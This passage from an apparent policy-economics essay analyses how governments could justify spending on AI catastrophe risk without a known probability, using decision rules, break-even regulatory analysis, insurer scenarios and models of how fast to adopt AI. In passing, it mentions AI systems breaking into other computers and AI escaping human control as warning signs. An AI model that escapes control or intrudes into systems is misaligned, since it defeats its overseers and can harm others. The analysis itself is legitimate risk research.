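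Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. If the probability of catastrophe is between 0.01% and 0.4%, the programme's net benefit runs from −0.96 to +0.6 units, so doing nothing has the smaller maximum regret, at 0.6 against 0.96. A second programme that removes half the risk and costs 6.5 units, or about $5.5 trillion, would gain 1.5 units at the top of the range and lose 6.3 at the bottom. Adding it as an option raises the maximum regret of doing nothing to 1.5. The original $850 billion programme still has a maximum regret of 0.96, so the rule now selects it. A lobbyist could therefore get the original programme approved by proposing a far more expensive one. Anderson and Zachary warn of this kind of gaming when firms compete for contracts.

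Under minimax regret, a government that can fund part of a programme should usually do so. Manski shows that splitting a population between two uncertain treatments balances the two possible mistakes. If funding a given share of the $850 billion programme removed the same share of the risk, the government would fund 98% of it under this rule for a probability range of 0.01% to 10%, and 38% for a range of 0.01% to 0.4%. Full funding would require a lower bound of at least 0.25%.

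Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, prefers the weighted rule for catastrophic risks, among which he includes runaway AI. The rule only requires an official to state the best and worst cases worth considering and how pessimistic to be. Those are value judgments that politicians and the public can understand. He finds the smooth model harder to use because it needs a numerical weight for each possible probability, and the lack of those weights may be the problem in the first place.

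The weighted rule considers only the lowest and highest estimates. If ten forecasters say 0.01% and one says 10%, it gives the same answer as if ten said 10% and one said 0.01%. Hurwicz proved that any rule must ignore everything between the extremes if it satisfies four conditions that seem harmless. One is that swapping results between possibilities makes no difference. Another is that listing two possibilities separately or as one makes no difference, provided that every option has the same result in both. The blog post on Hurwicz's rule praises the proof but concludes that looking only at the extremes is too restrictive.

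### When effectiveness is also a range

The comparison so far assumes that the programme removes exactly a tenth of the risk, but nobody knows the true fraction. If p is the risk and r is the fraction removed, the net benefit is 4,000 × p × r − 1. The table keeps the favourable range of 0.3% to 10% for p and also lets r vary. For averaging and the smooth model, it gives equal weight to the ends of each range and treats p and r as independent.

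| Rule | Programme removes 0.1% to 10% of the risk | Programme's effect is between a 10% increase and a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Approve | Reject |
| Unanimity | No verdict | No verdict |
| Maxmin | Reject | Reject |
| Hurwicz's rule | Approve if the worst case gets a weight below 25% | Approve if the worst case gets a weight below 0.5% |
| Minimax regret | Approve | Reject |
| Smooth model | Approve unless aversion to ambiguity is extreme | Reject |

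Maxmin now rejects the programme, because the worst case combines a high risk with a programme that barely reduces it. The expected loss is 400 units without the programme, while with it the expected loss could be 400.6. Raising the lower bound on the baseline risk wouldn't change this. Even if everyone agreed that the risk was exactly 10%, maxmin would reject the programme unless it was certain to remove at least 0.25% of that risk. If the programme's effect could be zero, maxmin would reject it at any level of risk.

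Giving more weight to the worst case favours the programme when only the baseline risk is uncertain. When the programme's effectiveness is uncertain too, this weighting counts against the programme, because in the worst case the money achieves nothing.

If the programme might raise the risk by as much as it might lower it, minimax regret also narrowly favours not funding it, because the maximum regret is 41 units with funding and 39 without. For all the rules to agree again, the government would need to know that the reduction itself, p × r, is at least 0.025 percentage points.

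### Weitzman's dismal theorem

These verdicts also assume that the loss is at most 4,000 units. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes has no upper limit. His main example in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) was global warming. Scientists have too little evidence to put narrow bounds on the possible damage, so there is a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its severity increases. An extra dollar also becomes more valuable as people become poorer. If its value rises fast enough compared with the fall in probability, the expected loss is infinite. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

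In a simplified example, suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is 1% × c. The chance of losing at least 99% of consumption is then 1 in 10,000, and the chance of losing at least 99.99% is 1 in a million. If the risk-aversion parameter, θ, is 2, an extra dollar when consumption is at fraction c of today's level is worth 1 ÷ c² times as much as it is today. If we ignore losses of more than 99%, these disasters add $0.99 to the amount people should pay now for a guarantee of one extra dollar in the future. If the cut-off is a loss of 99.99%, they add $100, and at 99.9999% they add $10,000. Without a cut-off, the amount has no limit.

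So whoever chooses the cut-off chooses the answer, although the probabilities at stake are far too small for anyone to measure.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which depend on the structure of the uncertainty and on risk aversion (Nordhaus 2010). Both matter in the simplified example. If the chance of falling below c were 1% × c³, the disasters would add less than three cents, whatever the cut-off. If θ were 0.5 instead of 2, they would add less than two cents, even with the original fat tail. Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) and later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011).

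The economic models of AI risk avoid an infinite loss by giving death a finite value, but their results still depend heavily on this limit. For example, Growiec and Prettner's very low survival minimum has the same effect as changing the limit.

The limit can also change what the decision rules recommend. If only living Americans count, the unanimity rule doesn't settle whether to fund the programme when the range is 0.01% to 10%. If their descendants over 1.6 million years count fully, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 6.4 million, and the rule supports the programme without any new evidence about the risk. But if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad whichever action the government takes, maxmin cannot distinguish between the options. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, a 2023 paper, notes that every decision rule is typically optimal under maxmin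 in such settings.

### Whether rational people need a single probability

Some philosophers think a rational person should never have only a range of probabilities for an event. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga imagines someone who is offered two bets on the same event, one right after the other. The first costs her $10 if the event happens and pays $15 if it doesn't. The second pays $15 if the event happens and costs her $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

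A person is offered two bets on an event. The first is favourable if the event's probability is below 60%, the second is favourable if it is above 40%, and taking both guarantees a profit. If her probability for the event is a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of each bet could be positive or negative. Rules for ranges therefore seem to allow her to refuse both bets and give up the guaranteed profit. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because at least one bet is favourable at any probability.

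A government could make the same mistake. Suppose it is considering both the safety programme and a plan to speed up AI development. The plan is worth two units ($1.7 trillion) but raises the risk by a twentieth of its original level, so its net benefit is 2 − 200p. This falls from +1.98 to −18 as p rises from 0.01% to 10%. Neither measure passes the unanimity rule by itself, but together they are worth 1 + 200p, which is positive at every probability. A government that judged them separately would adopt neither and be worse off whatever the true risk.

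The natural reply is to judge the measures together. Elga's bettor knows that both bets are coming, and the unanimity rule tells her to take the pair. Elga objects that once she has refused the first bet, that choice shouldn't affect whether the second is worth taking. This is a serious problem for someone who decides each case afresh without a plan, but less so for a government that can compare its policies in one budget. A cautious bettor who has taken the first bet also has a good reason to take the second, since it removes her risk.

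Another objection comes from Savage's axioms. According to Anderson and Zachary's summary of the research, any rule that doesn't imply a set of probabilities will sometimes break an axiom that seems appropriate for rational decisions. The reversal caused by the $5.5 trillion programme is an example.

Gilboa and Marinacci answer that the axioms require people to have a probability but don't determine which one. They describe a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five medical websites and gets figures from 25% to 53%. He could pick one, but a good reason for his choice should be acceptable to other people too. They think that if he has no such reason, it may be more rational to admit that he doesn't know than to base an important decision on an arbitrary number.

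Many people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains 50 black and 50 white balls, and another contains 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour they have to pick, and no single probability of drawing black from the second urn can justify both preferences. Farber thinks this caution can make sense outside the laboratory. If two models of a danger give completely different answers, we probably don't understand the danger, and the truth may be something neither model includes.

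That argument also counts against treating the range itself as certain. Someone who finds it arbitrary to put the risk at 1% has to explain why the range should run from 0.01% to 10%. For minimax regret, the lower end hardly matters here, since replacing 0.01% with zero moves the midpoint only from 5.005% to 5%. The upper end matters much more, since lowering it from 10% to 0.4% would make the rule reject the programme in a simple choice between funding it and doing nothing.

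## How governments decide when a probability is missing

US agencies rarely use formal rules for ranges. When officials know what a regulation costs but not how much harm it will prevent, they usually calculate how much harm it would have to prevent to justify its cost. This is the same break-even calculation as for the $850 billion programme, and agencies have used it for regulations on terrorism, food poisoning and prison rape.

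### What Circular A-4 requires

Under Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issued in 2003, an agency that expects important benefits it can't quantify should carry out a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis to find how small those benefits could be before the regulation stopped being worthwhile. If the regulation's effects exceed $1 billion a year, the agency must also analyse the uncertainty formally, for example by running simulations based on experts' probabilities. The effects of an AI measure on the scale Jones discusses would far exceed that amount.

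If the science is too uncertain for probabilities, the agency may describe several scenarios without saying how likely each is. Farber complains that officials get no guidance on how to construct or use these scenarios.

In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced the circular with a version that lowered the standard discount rate to 2%. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that version and restore the old one, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. If a measure's benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% instead of 2% raises its break-even probability by about 60%. According to Sunstein, officials treat the circular as binding, even when they disagree with it, until a formal process changes it, although nobody can enforce it in court.

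### Sunstein's case for bounds

Sunstein argues in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) that break-even analysis helps most when officials can identify a lower or upper bound on the benefits. If a regulation costs $200 million a year, for example, a lower bound of $200 million on its yearly benefits is enough to justify it. Sunstein thinks officials who say a regulation passes the break-even test are often relying on a lower bound they haven't stated, and that they should state it.

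When there is no bound, he suggests comparing the benefit with harms that already have an official price. A nonfatal injury, for example, shouldn't count for more than a statistical life. This comparison helps to value a loss, but it can't show how probable the loss is.

If comparisons don't help either, an agency can still list the assumptions under which the regulation would be worth its cost. Sunstein calls this a "conditional justification". It lets others check and revisit the assumptions, but it doesn't settle whether to go ahead.

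Sunstein's hardest example is a regulation to prevent a financial crisis. The regulation might cost between $300 million and $5 billion, and a crisis might cost between $150 billion and $51 trillion. With the highest regulatory cost and the smallest crisis, the regulation has to lower the probability of a crisis by 1 in 30 to break even, which Sunstein finds both high and speculative for a single rule. With the lowest regulatory cost and the largest crisis, a reduction of 1 in 170,000 is enough. Uncertainty about the two costs alone therefore changes the required reduction by a factor of more than 5,000.

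Sunstein accepts that break-even analysis may be impossible in some such cases, so officials may just have to pick. But he rejects a general presumption against regulating until someone proves that the benefits exceed the costs. He thinks that presumption is arbitrary when the benefits could be very large, since it can be rational to insure against a danger without knowing its probability.

### Three regulations and their missing numbers

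Drivers of cars and other light vehicles kill about 210 Americans a year by reversing over them. Many of the victims are small children, and in 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to widen the area that drivers can see behind them. The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, responded with a regulation that in practice requires a camera in every new light vehicle from May 2018. NHTSA predicted in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) that 73% of new vehicles would have cameras by then even without the regulation. Each year, equipping the rest would cost $546 million to $620 million and save 13 to 15 lives. NHTSA valued the benefits, including the injuries and damage avoided, at $265 million to $396 million.

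That leaves a gap of $150 million to $355 million a year. The department pointed to benefits it hadn't priced, including protection for children and disabled people and easier parking. Sunstein notes that it did no formal break-even analysis, and he tries to estimate a lower bound for these benefits himself. He suggests that easier driving is worth at least $30 per vehicle, which he says adds $180 million. That total would require six million vehicles, but he mentions only 60,000. Americans buy roughly 16 million new vehicles a year, so the 27% without cameras would number about 4.3 million, and the benefit would be about $130 million. He also cites research in which parents value a young child's life at $18 million, twice the standard figure at the time, which adds $45 million. The two additions close the gap only if the costs are near the bottom of NHTSA's range and the benefits are near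 the top.

The $30 figure is also an assumption. Sunstein acknowledges that a camera costs about $45 for many cars and that many buyers don't seem willing to pay that much. Their reluctance suggests an upper bound on what the camera is worth to them rather than a lower bound, though he replies that people may value it more once they have used it.

The second case is a counter-terrorism rule that the Department of Homeland Security proposed in 2011. It would have restricted sales of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that Timothy McVeigh used to blow up a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Sunstein reproduces the department's calculation in an appendix. The department put the loss from the bombing at $1.35 billion, counting $6 million for each of the 168 people killed, plus costs such as replacing the building. The rule would cost about $95.5 million a year, so it would break even if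 it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years.

This calculation doesn't show how often such attacks would happen without the rule, or what share of them the rule would stop. If the rule stopped half of them, they would have to happen about every seven years to justify its cost. The department assumed a minimum rate without establishing it, since the country had seen one attack of this kind in the previous 16 years and a single event is weak evidence for such a rate.

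The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had better information for its 2015 regulation requiring food factories to identify and control hazards. FDA's *FSMA Final Rulemaking for Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Hazard Analysis* estimates that the foods it covers cause 903,000 illnesses a year, at a total cost of $2.2 billion. The regulation costs American factories $382 million a year, so it breaks even if it prevents about 17% of the illnesses, or 157,000. But the summary table lists the health benefits as "Not Quantified", and the FDA presents the 17% as the reduction needed to break even, not as a forecast or a lower bound on what the regulation will prevent.

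The threshold also leaves out the $820 million a year in costs to foreign factories. If those costs count, the regulation has to prevent about 55% of the illnesses. American consumers may pay part of these costs through higher prices, so leaving them out makes the regulation look easier to justify than it is.

The table compares the information behind each regulation with the information behind the $850 billion AI safety programme.

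| Measure | How often the harm happens | Share the measure prevents | Value of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear cameras | About 210 deaths a year | 28% to 33%, based on tests with drivers | Partly unpriced |
| Food factories | 903,000 illnesses a year | Unknown, but at least 17% needed | $2.2 billion a year |
| Ammonium nitrate | Unknown | Unknown | $1.35 billion per attack |
| AI safety programme | Disputed | Assumed to be a tenth | $3,400 trillion |

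The AI programme most resembles the ammonium nitrate rule, because in both cases analysts can estimate the loss much better than its probability or the share of it that the measure would prevent. Congress had also ordered the camera and food regulations, so neither depended on passing a cost-benefit test. A safety programme without such an order would depend more on that test.

### When a threshold passes for a floor

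A low break-even point can make a measure look justified even if nobody has shown that the true figure is higher. Sunstein warns of a related trick, in which an agency divides a large cost into tiny amounts. The Department of Justice calculated that, to justify one requirement on wheelchair access to toilets, the unpriced benefits had to be worth about $2.20 per visit. Someone who made 600 visits a year would have to value that access at more than $1,300 a year. Similarly, the $850 billion programme has to lower the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 4,000, but evidence is still needed to show whether it can.

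In their 2011 book *Terror, Security, and Money*, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied break-even analysis to American security spending. They calculated that the increase in domestic security spending after September 2001 would be worthwhile only if it stopped more than 1,600 attacks a year, or more than four a day, on the scale of the failed 2010 car bomb in Times Square. They considered this number wildly implausible and concluded that much of the extra spending was wasted.

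Their result depends on the size of the attack. If the spending prevented attacks as destructive as those of September 2001, it would have to stop far fewer to justify its cost. An agency can therefore lower its threshold by assuming a worse attack, and assuming an AI catastrophe that kills everyone lowers it further than any other scenario. Comparing the threshold with a probability is valid only if the probability and the loss refer to the same scenario.

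Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that agencies can produce reliable bounds. He accepts that a bound requires less knowledge than a point estimate. But agencies turn to break-even analysis only when they know too little for a point estimate, and if they can't estimate the middle of a range, they may not be able to estimate its ends either.

He expects officials to go wrong mostly by dismissing disasters. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident come to treat a small risk as zero, and colleagues who share their assumptions don't correct them. Agencies failed to anticipate terrorists flying airliners into buildings and a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. Officials may also ask whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point, which is the wrong test if there is a small chance that the harm exceeds it by a large margin.

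Mueller and Stewart argue that security agencies make the opposite mistake. Both criticisms can be right, because an agency that works to prevent attacks has different habits from one that approves oil rigs. A government's lower bound on the probability of an AI catastrophe may therefore depend on which department sets it. A department that promotes the AI industry would probably set it lower than a department responsible for national security.

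### Guessing openly

A more direct remedy is to require agencies to give a number. In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, Masur and Eric Posner (2016) examined every major US regulation from 2010 to 2013. (Eric Posner is the son of the judge who wrote *Catastrophe*.) They found many cases in which agencies had not put a full dollar value on the benefits or costs, and concluded that in most of them the agencies could have estimated at least part of the missing value.

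Masur and Posner suspect that agencies have reasons to avoid numbers. Admitting that a regulation fails a cost-benefit test is embarrassing and invites lawsuits, and companies can challenge any estimate with one of their own. But leaving benefits out can also defeat a good regulation. When the Environmental Protection Agency limited mercury emissions from power plants, it put the cost at $9.6 billion and the mercury-related benefits at about $5 million, which covered only harm to children whose mothers had eaten contaminated fish while pregnant. The agency described other harms at length, including heart disease and memory loss, but gave them no dollar value. The Supreme Court ruled against the regulation in 2015 because the agency had not considered costs early enough, and Masur and Posner think the gap between the two figures influenced the judges.

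They argue that officials should make their best guess at an unquantified benefit rather than count it as zero, then test the guess against evidence after the regulation takes effect and revise it. Different agencies should also use the same estimates for the same things.

For most regulations this is a good answer to the problem of supposed floors, because a bad guess about food poisoning will show up in the illness figures. A guess about extinction can't be tested in the same way. Ten years without a catastrophe would be expected whether the baseline risk was 0.1% or 1%, so it would barely help officials tell which was right. They could still revise their estimates of the earlier steps, such as how capable AI has become and how often it escapes human control.

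The US government has set a shared official number for a deeply uncertain danger before. In 2010 a group of US agencies agreed on a figure for the "social cost of carbon", the damage that each extra ton of carbon dioxide does to the world. Sunstein, who helped convene the group, gives the central value as $21.40 per ton, with a range of $4.70 to $64.90. Agencies then had to use these figures instead of choosing their own. In 2013 a similar group raised the central value to about $36.

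An official range for AI risk would make agencies consistent and give critics something definite to challenge. If the lower end exceeded a programme's break-even point, that would settle within government whether the programme was worth funding. But the carbon figures came from models of temperature, sea level and economic damage, which researchers could test at least partly against observations, while a committee on AI risk would have to start from surveys and arguments. Its figure could also become outdated quickly because such official documents are, according to Sunstein, slow and costly to change.

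### Catastrophes without probabilities

Farber's 2022 proposals are for dangers on which no such committee could agree, such as runaway AI. He rejects leaving everything to officials' intuition, because a catastrophe is likely to be far outside their experience. Instead, he wants the budget office to tell agencies how to build scenarios and which formal decision methods they can apply to the scenarios, including the weighted average of the best and worst cases.

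Farber would borrow a framework from federal environmental reviews for the written analysis. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, had long required agencies to say what information was missing, explain why it mattered and summarise the credible evidence. Agencies had to include catastrophic effects, even those with a low probability, if the analysis had credible scientific support and was not pure conjecture. Farber liked the framework partly because agencies and courts already knew how to use it. That advantage has shrunk because the council withdrew its regulations in 2025, but another body could adopt the same wording.

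This approach requires only evidence that a danger could happen, not a lower bound on its probability, for a government to consider it. That is a much easier test than showing a probability of at least 0.25%. An agency could meet it for AI by citing systems that have broken into other computers and explaining how a stronger system might do more. The agency would still have to decide how much to spend, and credible evidence of a danger is compatible with a risk as low as 0.01%.

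Farber also describes several versions of a precautionary principle that Sunstein has proposed for catastrophes. The mildest requires regulators to consider disasters even if they are very unlikely. A stronger version has them pay extra for a margin of safety, as insurance buyers do, with the size of the margin depending on its price. The strongest has them identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. Only the strongest would clearly commit a government to large spending without a probability, and Farber warns that such worst-case rules are crude when precautions are expensive.

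Legislators can also decide themselves that a danger is serious enough to act on, as Congress did with reversing cars. Elected politicians then answer for the judgement, and officials don't have to present it as a calculation. Farber's *Breaking Bad?* lists guidance from statutes among the alternatives to break-even analysis.

### AI regulations and the insurers' exercise

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of compliance but not the cost or probability of an AI catastrophe. It expected a company to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Legislators added the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models later, during negotiations.

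California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets a threshold for the size of a disaster but no minimum probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. At $10 million per life, 50 deaths are a loss of $500 million, so a requirement that cost $50 million a year would break even if it prevented one such incident every ten years. The losses that count as catastrophic under the law are millions of times smaller than the one in Jones's model, so the probabilities needed to justify spending on them are correspondingly higher.

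An existing US programme could help estimate losses between these extremes. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose copying the Treasury's yearly "data call" on terrorism, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and insurers estimate what they and the government would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud computing provider with malicious software. Participation has been compulsory since 2017, except for small insurers, and at least 90% of relevant insurers respond. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

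The proposal appeared in August 2026, four months after the Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve met leading banks to discuss the dangers of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Officials would write scenarios for AI, such as the collapse of the financial system or critical infrastructure. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that an AI disaster might be global and trigger other disasters, making it far harder to model than a bomb in one city. They reply that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001, and that the terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

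Insurers would estimate the loss from an attack but not its probability, so the data call could change the break-even point but couldn't on its own show that the risk exceeds it. Insured losses also leave out much of the harm. In an earlier scenario about a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, the Treasury told insurers to count only medical expenses when estimating claims for injured workers. An insurer's total is therefore closer to a lower bound on the loss than to a full estimate.

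Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, would have underwriters estimate probabilities too. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. One team writes detailed scenarios, and an independent team of underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. Repeating the process moves disasters from the third group into the second.

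This method could produce a lower bound, because disasters that nobody has thought of can only add to the total. Suppose the underwriters agree that each of 30 routes to extinction has at least a 0.01% chance of happening in the next decade. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 0.3%, which is above the $850 billion programme's break-even point. But if the underwriters give every scenario 0.01% because they can't distinguish it from 0.0001%, the total mainly reflects how many scenarios the first team wrote.

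Carpenter and his co-authors expect underwriters to calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers, because underwriters are used to making estimates with money at stake. That is plausible for a cyberattack, where an insurer who sets the price too low will have to pay the claims. It is much less plausible for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Underwriters would then have no more reason to be accurate than the forecasters whose estimates are already in dispute.

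## What a floor leaves open: how much, which risk first and when

A lower bound above the break-even point is enough to justify starting a safety programme. A government still has to decide how much to spend, which danger to deal with first, and whether to act now or wait until it knows more.

### How much to spend

Suppose the government can buy the $850 billion programme many times over, and each round removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. The first round breaks even at a baseline risk of 0.25%. The second has less risk left to remove, so it breaks even at 0.28%, and the third at 0.31%. A lower bound of 0.3% therefore justifies two rounds, or $1.7 trillion. If the risk is 1%, the best number of rounds is 14, and if it is 5%, the best number is 29. (These figures ignore the fact that each further payment hurts more as people get poorer, which would shrink the largest budgets.)

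The lower bound sets a minimum budget. How much more to spend depends on the mean probability of catastrophe, because the expected benefit of each round of spending is proportional to that mean. If probabilities of 0.3%, 1% and 5% are equally likely, the mean is 2.1% and the best number of rounds is 21.

The table shows how much each budget costs the country, in expectation, compared with the best budget for the true risk.

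| True risk | Budget of $1.7 trillion | Budget of $11.9 trillion | Budget of $24.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0 | $4.3 trillion | $15 trillion |
| 1% | $9.6 trillion | 0 | $6.6 trillion |
| 5% | $107 trillion | $18 trillion | 0 |

Spending far too little costs about seven times as much here as spending far too much. A government that overspends can't waste more than its budget, but the loss from underspending keeps growing with the risk. The best budget for the mean risk already accounts for both kinds of mistake, so this difference doesn't justify adding a safety margin to it.

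Overspending can also lead to deaths. If an AI safety programme used up $850 billion without reducing the risk, the same money could have saved 85,000 people through road safety or medical care that only just passed the test at $10 million per life.

Jones writes that people are "very likely underinvesting" in reducing AI risk, and that this holds even if they care only about themselves. Philanthropic spending is about $1.8 billion in 2026. Even without working out the best amount, we need to know how quickly the returns to spending diminish to tell whether the country should spend more.

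With the square-root returns described earlier, the next dollar after the first $1.8 billion pays for itself if the risk is above about 0.04%, so a lower bound of 0.3% shows that spending should rise. With the weaker early returns in Jones's baseline, the next dollar pays for itself only if the risk is above about 2.5%. At a risk of 1%, the country would already be spending too much. The case for spending more therefore needs a defensible lower bound on what the next dollar achieves as well as on the risk.

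### Which danger to deal with first

Governments also have to think about pandemics, nuclear terrorism and other catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that funding every programme whose benefit exceeds its cost can be a mistake when the programmes are large compared with the economy.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes that are certain to happen at a later date unless people pay to avert them. Each would halve consumption, so the two together would cut it to a quarter of today's level. Welfare at each date is −1 divided by consumption (a risk-aversion parameter, θ, of 2), with no discounting. If today's consumption is 1, doing nothing gives a total welfare of −1 − 4 = −5. If averting catastrophes were free, averting one would raise total welfare to −3 and averting both to −2.

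People would give up 40% of their consumption at both dates to avert either catastrophe alone, since −3 ÷ 0.6 = −5. They would give up 60% to avert both, since −2 ÷ 0.4 = −5. Their willingness to pay to avert both is therefore less than 80%, the sum of the separate amounts.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each programme passes the usual test, because 35% is less than 40%. But the best choice is to avert only one:

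| Catastrophes averted | Share of consumption left after paying | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | −5 |
| One | 65% | −4.62 |
| Both | 42.25% | −4.73 |

The 40% figure assumes that the other catastrophe will still happen, which would leave people so poor that a further halving of consumption would hurt a great deal. Once they have averted one catastrophe, they can expect to be better off, so averting the second is worth only a third of their remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs.

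Choosing the most valuable programme first can also give the wrong answer. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting one catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while averting each of two others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. A government that could avert only one should choose the first, but a government that can avert any number should avert only the other two. In general, the only reliable method is to compare every combination of programmes.

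Martin and Pindyck apply their model to seven dangers, not including AI, using rough estimates of their probability, damage and cost. With risk aversion (θ) at 2, people would pay 34% of consumption to avert all seven, although the amounts they would pay to avert each one alone add up to 46%. The best policy is to avert a major virus outbreak, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With θ at 4, the best policy also averts a climate catastrophe but no longer averts bioterrorism or storms, even though averting either is still worth more than it costs. In Martin and Pindyck's estimates, a climate catastrophe is rare but very damaging, so it matters more to people who are more averse to risk.

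Martin and Pindyck call these numbers speculative. The effect is also weak for small programmes unless there are many of them. If a government faced many dangers, and averting each was worth 2% of consumption but cost 1.5%, it should avert 17 of them if θ is 2, but only six if θ is 4. If θ is 1, the ordinary test works for programmes of any size. Spread over ten years, the $850 billion programme costs about 0.3% of GDP a year, so it would hardly affect the case for anything else, though the much larger budgets that Jones calculates could.

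Extinction also differs from a fall in consumption. Suppose AI and an engineered virus each have an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. Removing the AI risk saves 9% of the population in expectation if the virus risk remains, because the virus might still kill everyone. If the government has already removed the virus risk, removing the AI risk saves the full 10%. Averting one extinction therefore makes averting the other more valuable, the opposite of what happens in Martin and Pindyck's example. Jones notes that his model could include other extinction risks through the discount factor, and expects little change if those risks are small.

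Suppose a government has $850 billion for a single programme, and one option would cut the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of the population from 5% to 4%. That is worth $3.4 trillion. The AI programme is worth $1 trillion if the risk from AI is 0.3%, and the risk would have to be about 1% for it to match the pandemic programme. A lower bound of 0.3% is therefore enough to justify the AI programme by itself, but not to choose it over the pandemic programme.

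The government can rank two programmes using bounds alone only if the lowest credible benefit of one exceeds the highest credible benefit of the other. Ranges for catastrophic risks are usually too wide for this, so dividing a shared budget requires mean estimates of each programme's benefit. These estimates must cover the same period and count deaths in the same way. Comparing a cautious lower bound for AI with a best estimate for pandemics would favour the pandemic programme even if the two were equally good.

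The estimates should also allow for policies that reduce more than one risk. Martin and Pindyck suggest treating nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism as one danger if the same policy would prevent both. Vaccines and disease monitoring could also protect people from a virus that someone designed with AI's help, and an estimate that covered only natural pandemics would leave out that benefit.

### How quickly to adopt AI

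The earlier calculation of the tolerable risk from AI treats adoption as a single decision. In practice, a society can adopt AI in some parts of the economy and see what happens before going further. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a society should adopt a technology when it doesn't know whether the technology is dangerous and may be unable to give it up later.

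In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more the technology has improved. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck with a harmful technology. The safest sectors therefore switch first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with the following assumptions:

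- There is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. They chose this by doubling a survey estimate of about 10% for existential risk, because their model also covers lesser harms.
- If it is harmful, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average.
- Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back.
- The yearly damage in a sector is one to five times what it produces.

If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. The formula implies that the safest sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer. They should wait because the technology's potential damage also grows faster, and because more of its benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay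 gives up relatively little. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead supports faster adoption.

The right delay also depends on the initial probability. If it were 2% instead of 20%, the same formula would give full adoption after about 14 years for the slower-growing technology and 23 years for the faster one. Since a higher probability always means a longer delay, a lower bound on the probability gives a minimum delay, much as it gives a minimum budget.

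These delays depend on people learning at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that many harms show up only in real use, so holding back would also delay learning. In his two-stage model, adopting AI fully in the first stage reveals whether it is harmful. Suppose harmful AI does twice as much damage as good, and the second stage counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 50%. With learning, full adoption is worthwhile up to about a 66% chance of harm if people can later give AI up, but only up to about 34% if they can't. If they can't give it up and the chance of harm is 50%, they should adopt it halfway.

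Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and respond to. The argument works poorly for extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it. It could still apply to warning signs, such as an AI that escapes human control without doing lasting damage. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use in a few sectors may help people learn, and that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

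Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend that a regulator limit how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. This policy gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it stands to gain. The regulator still needs a probability, though, because it sets the limit using an initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful.

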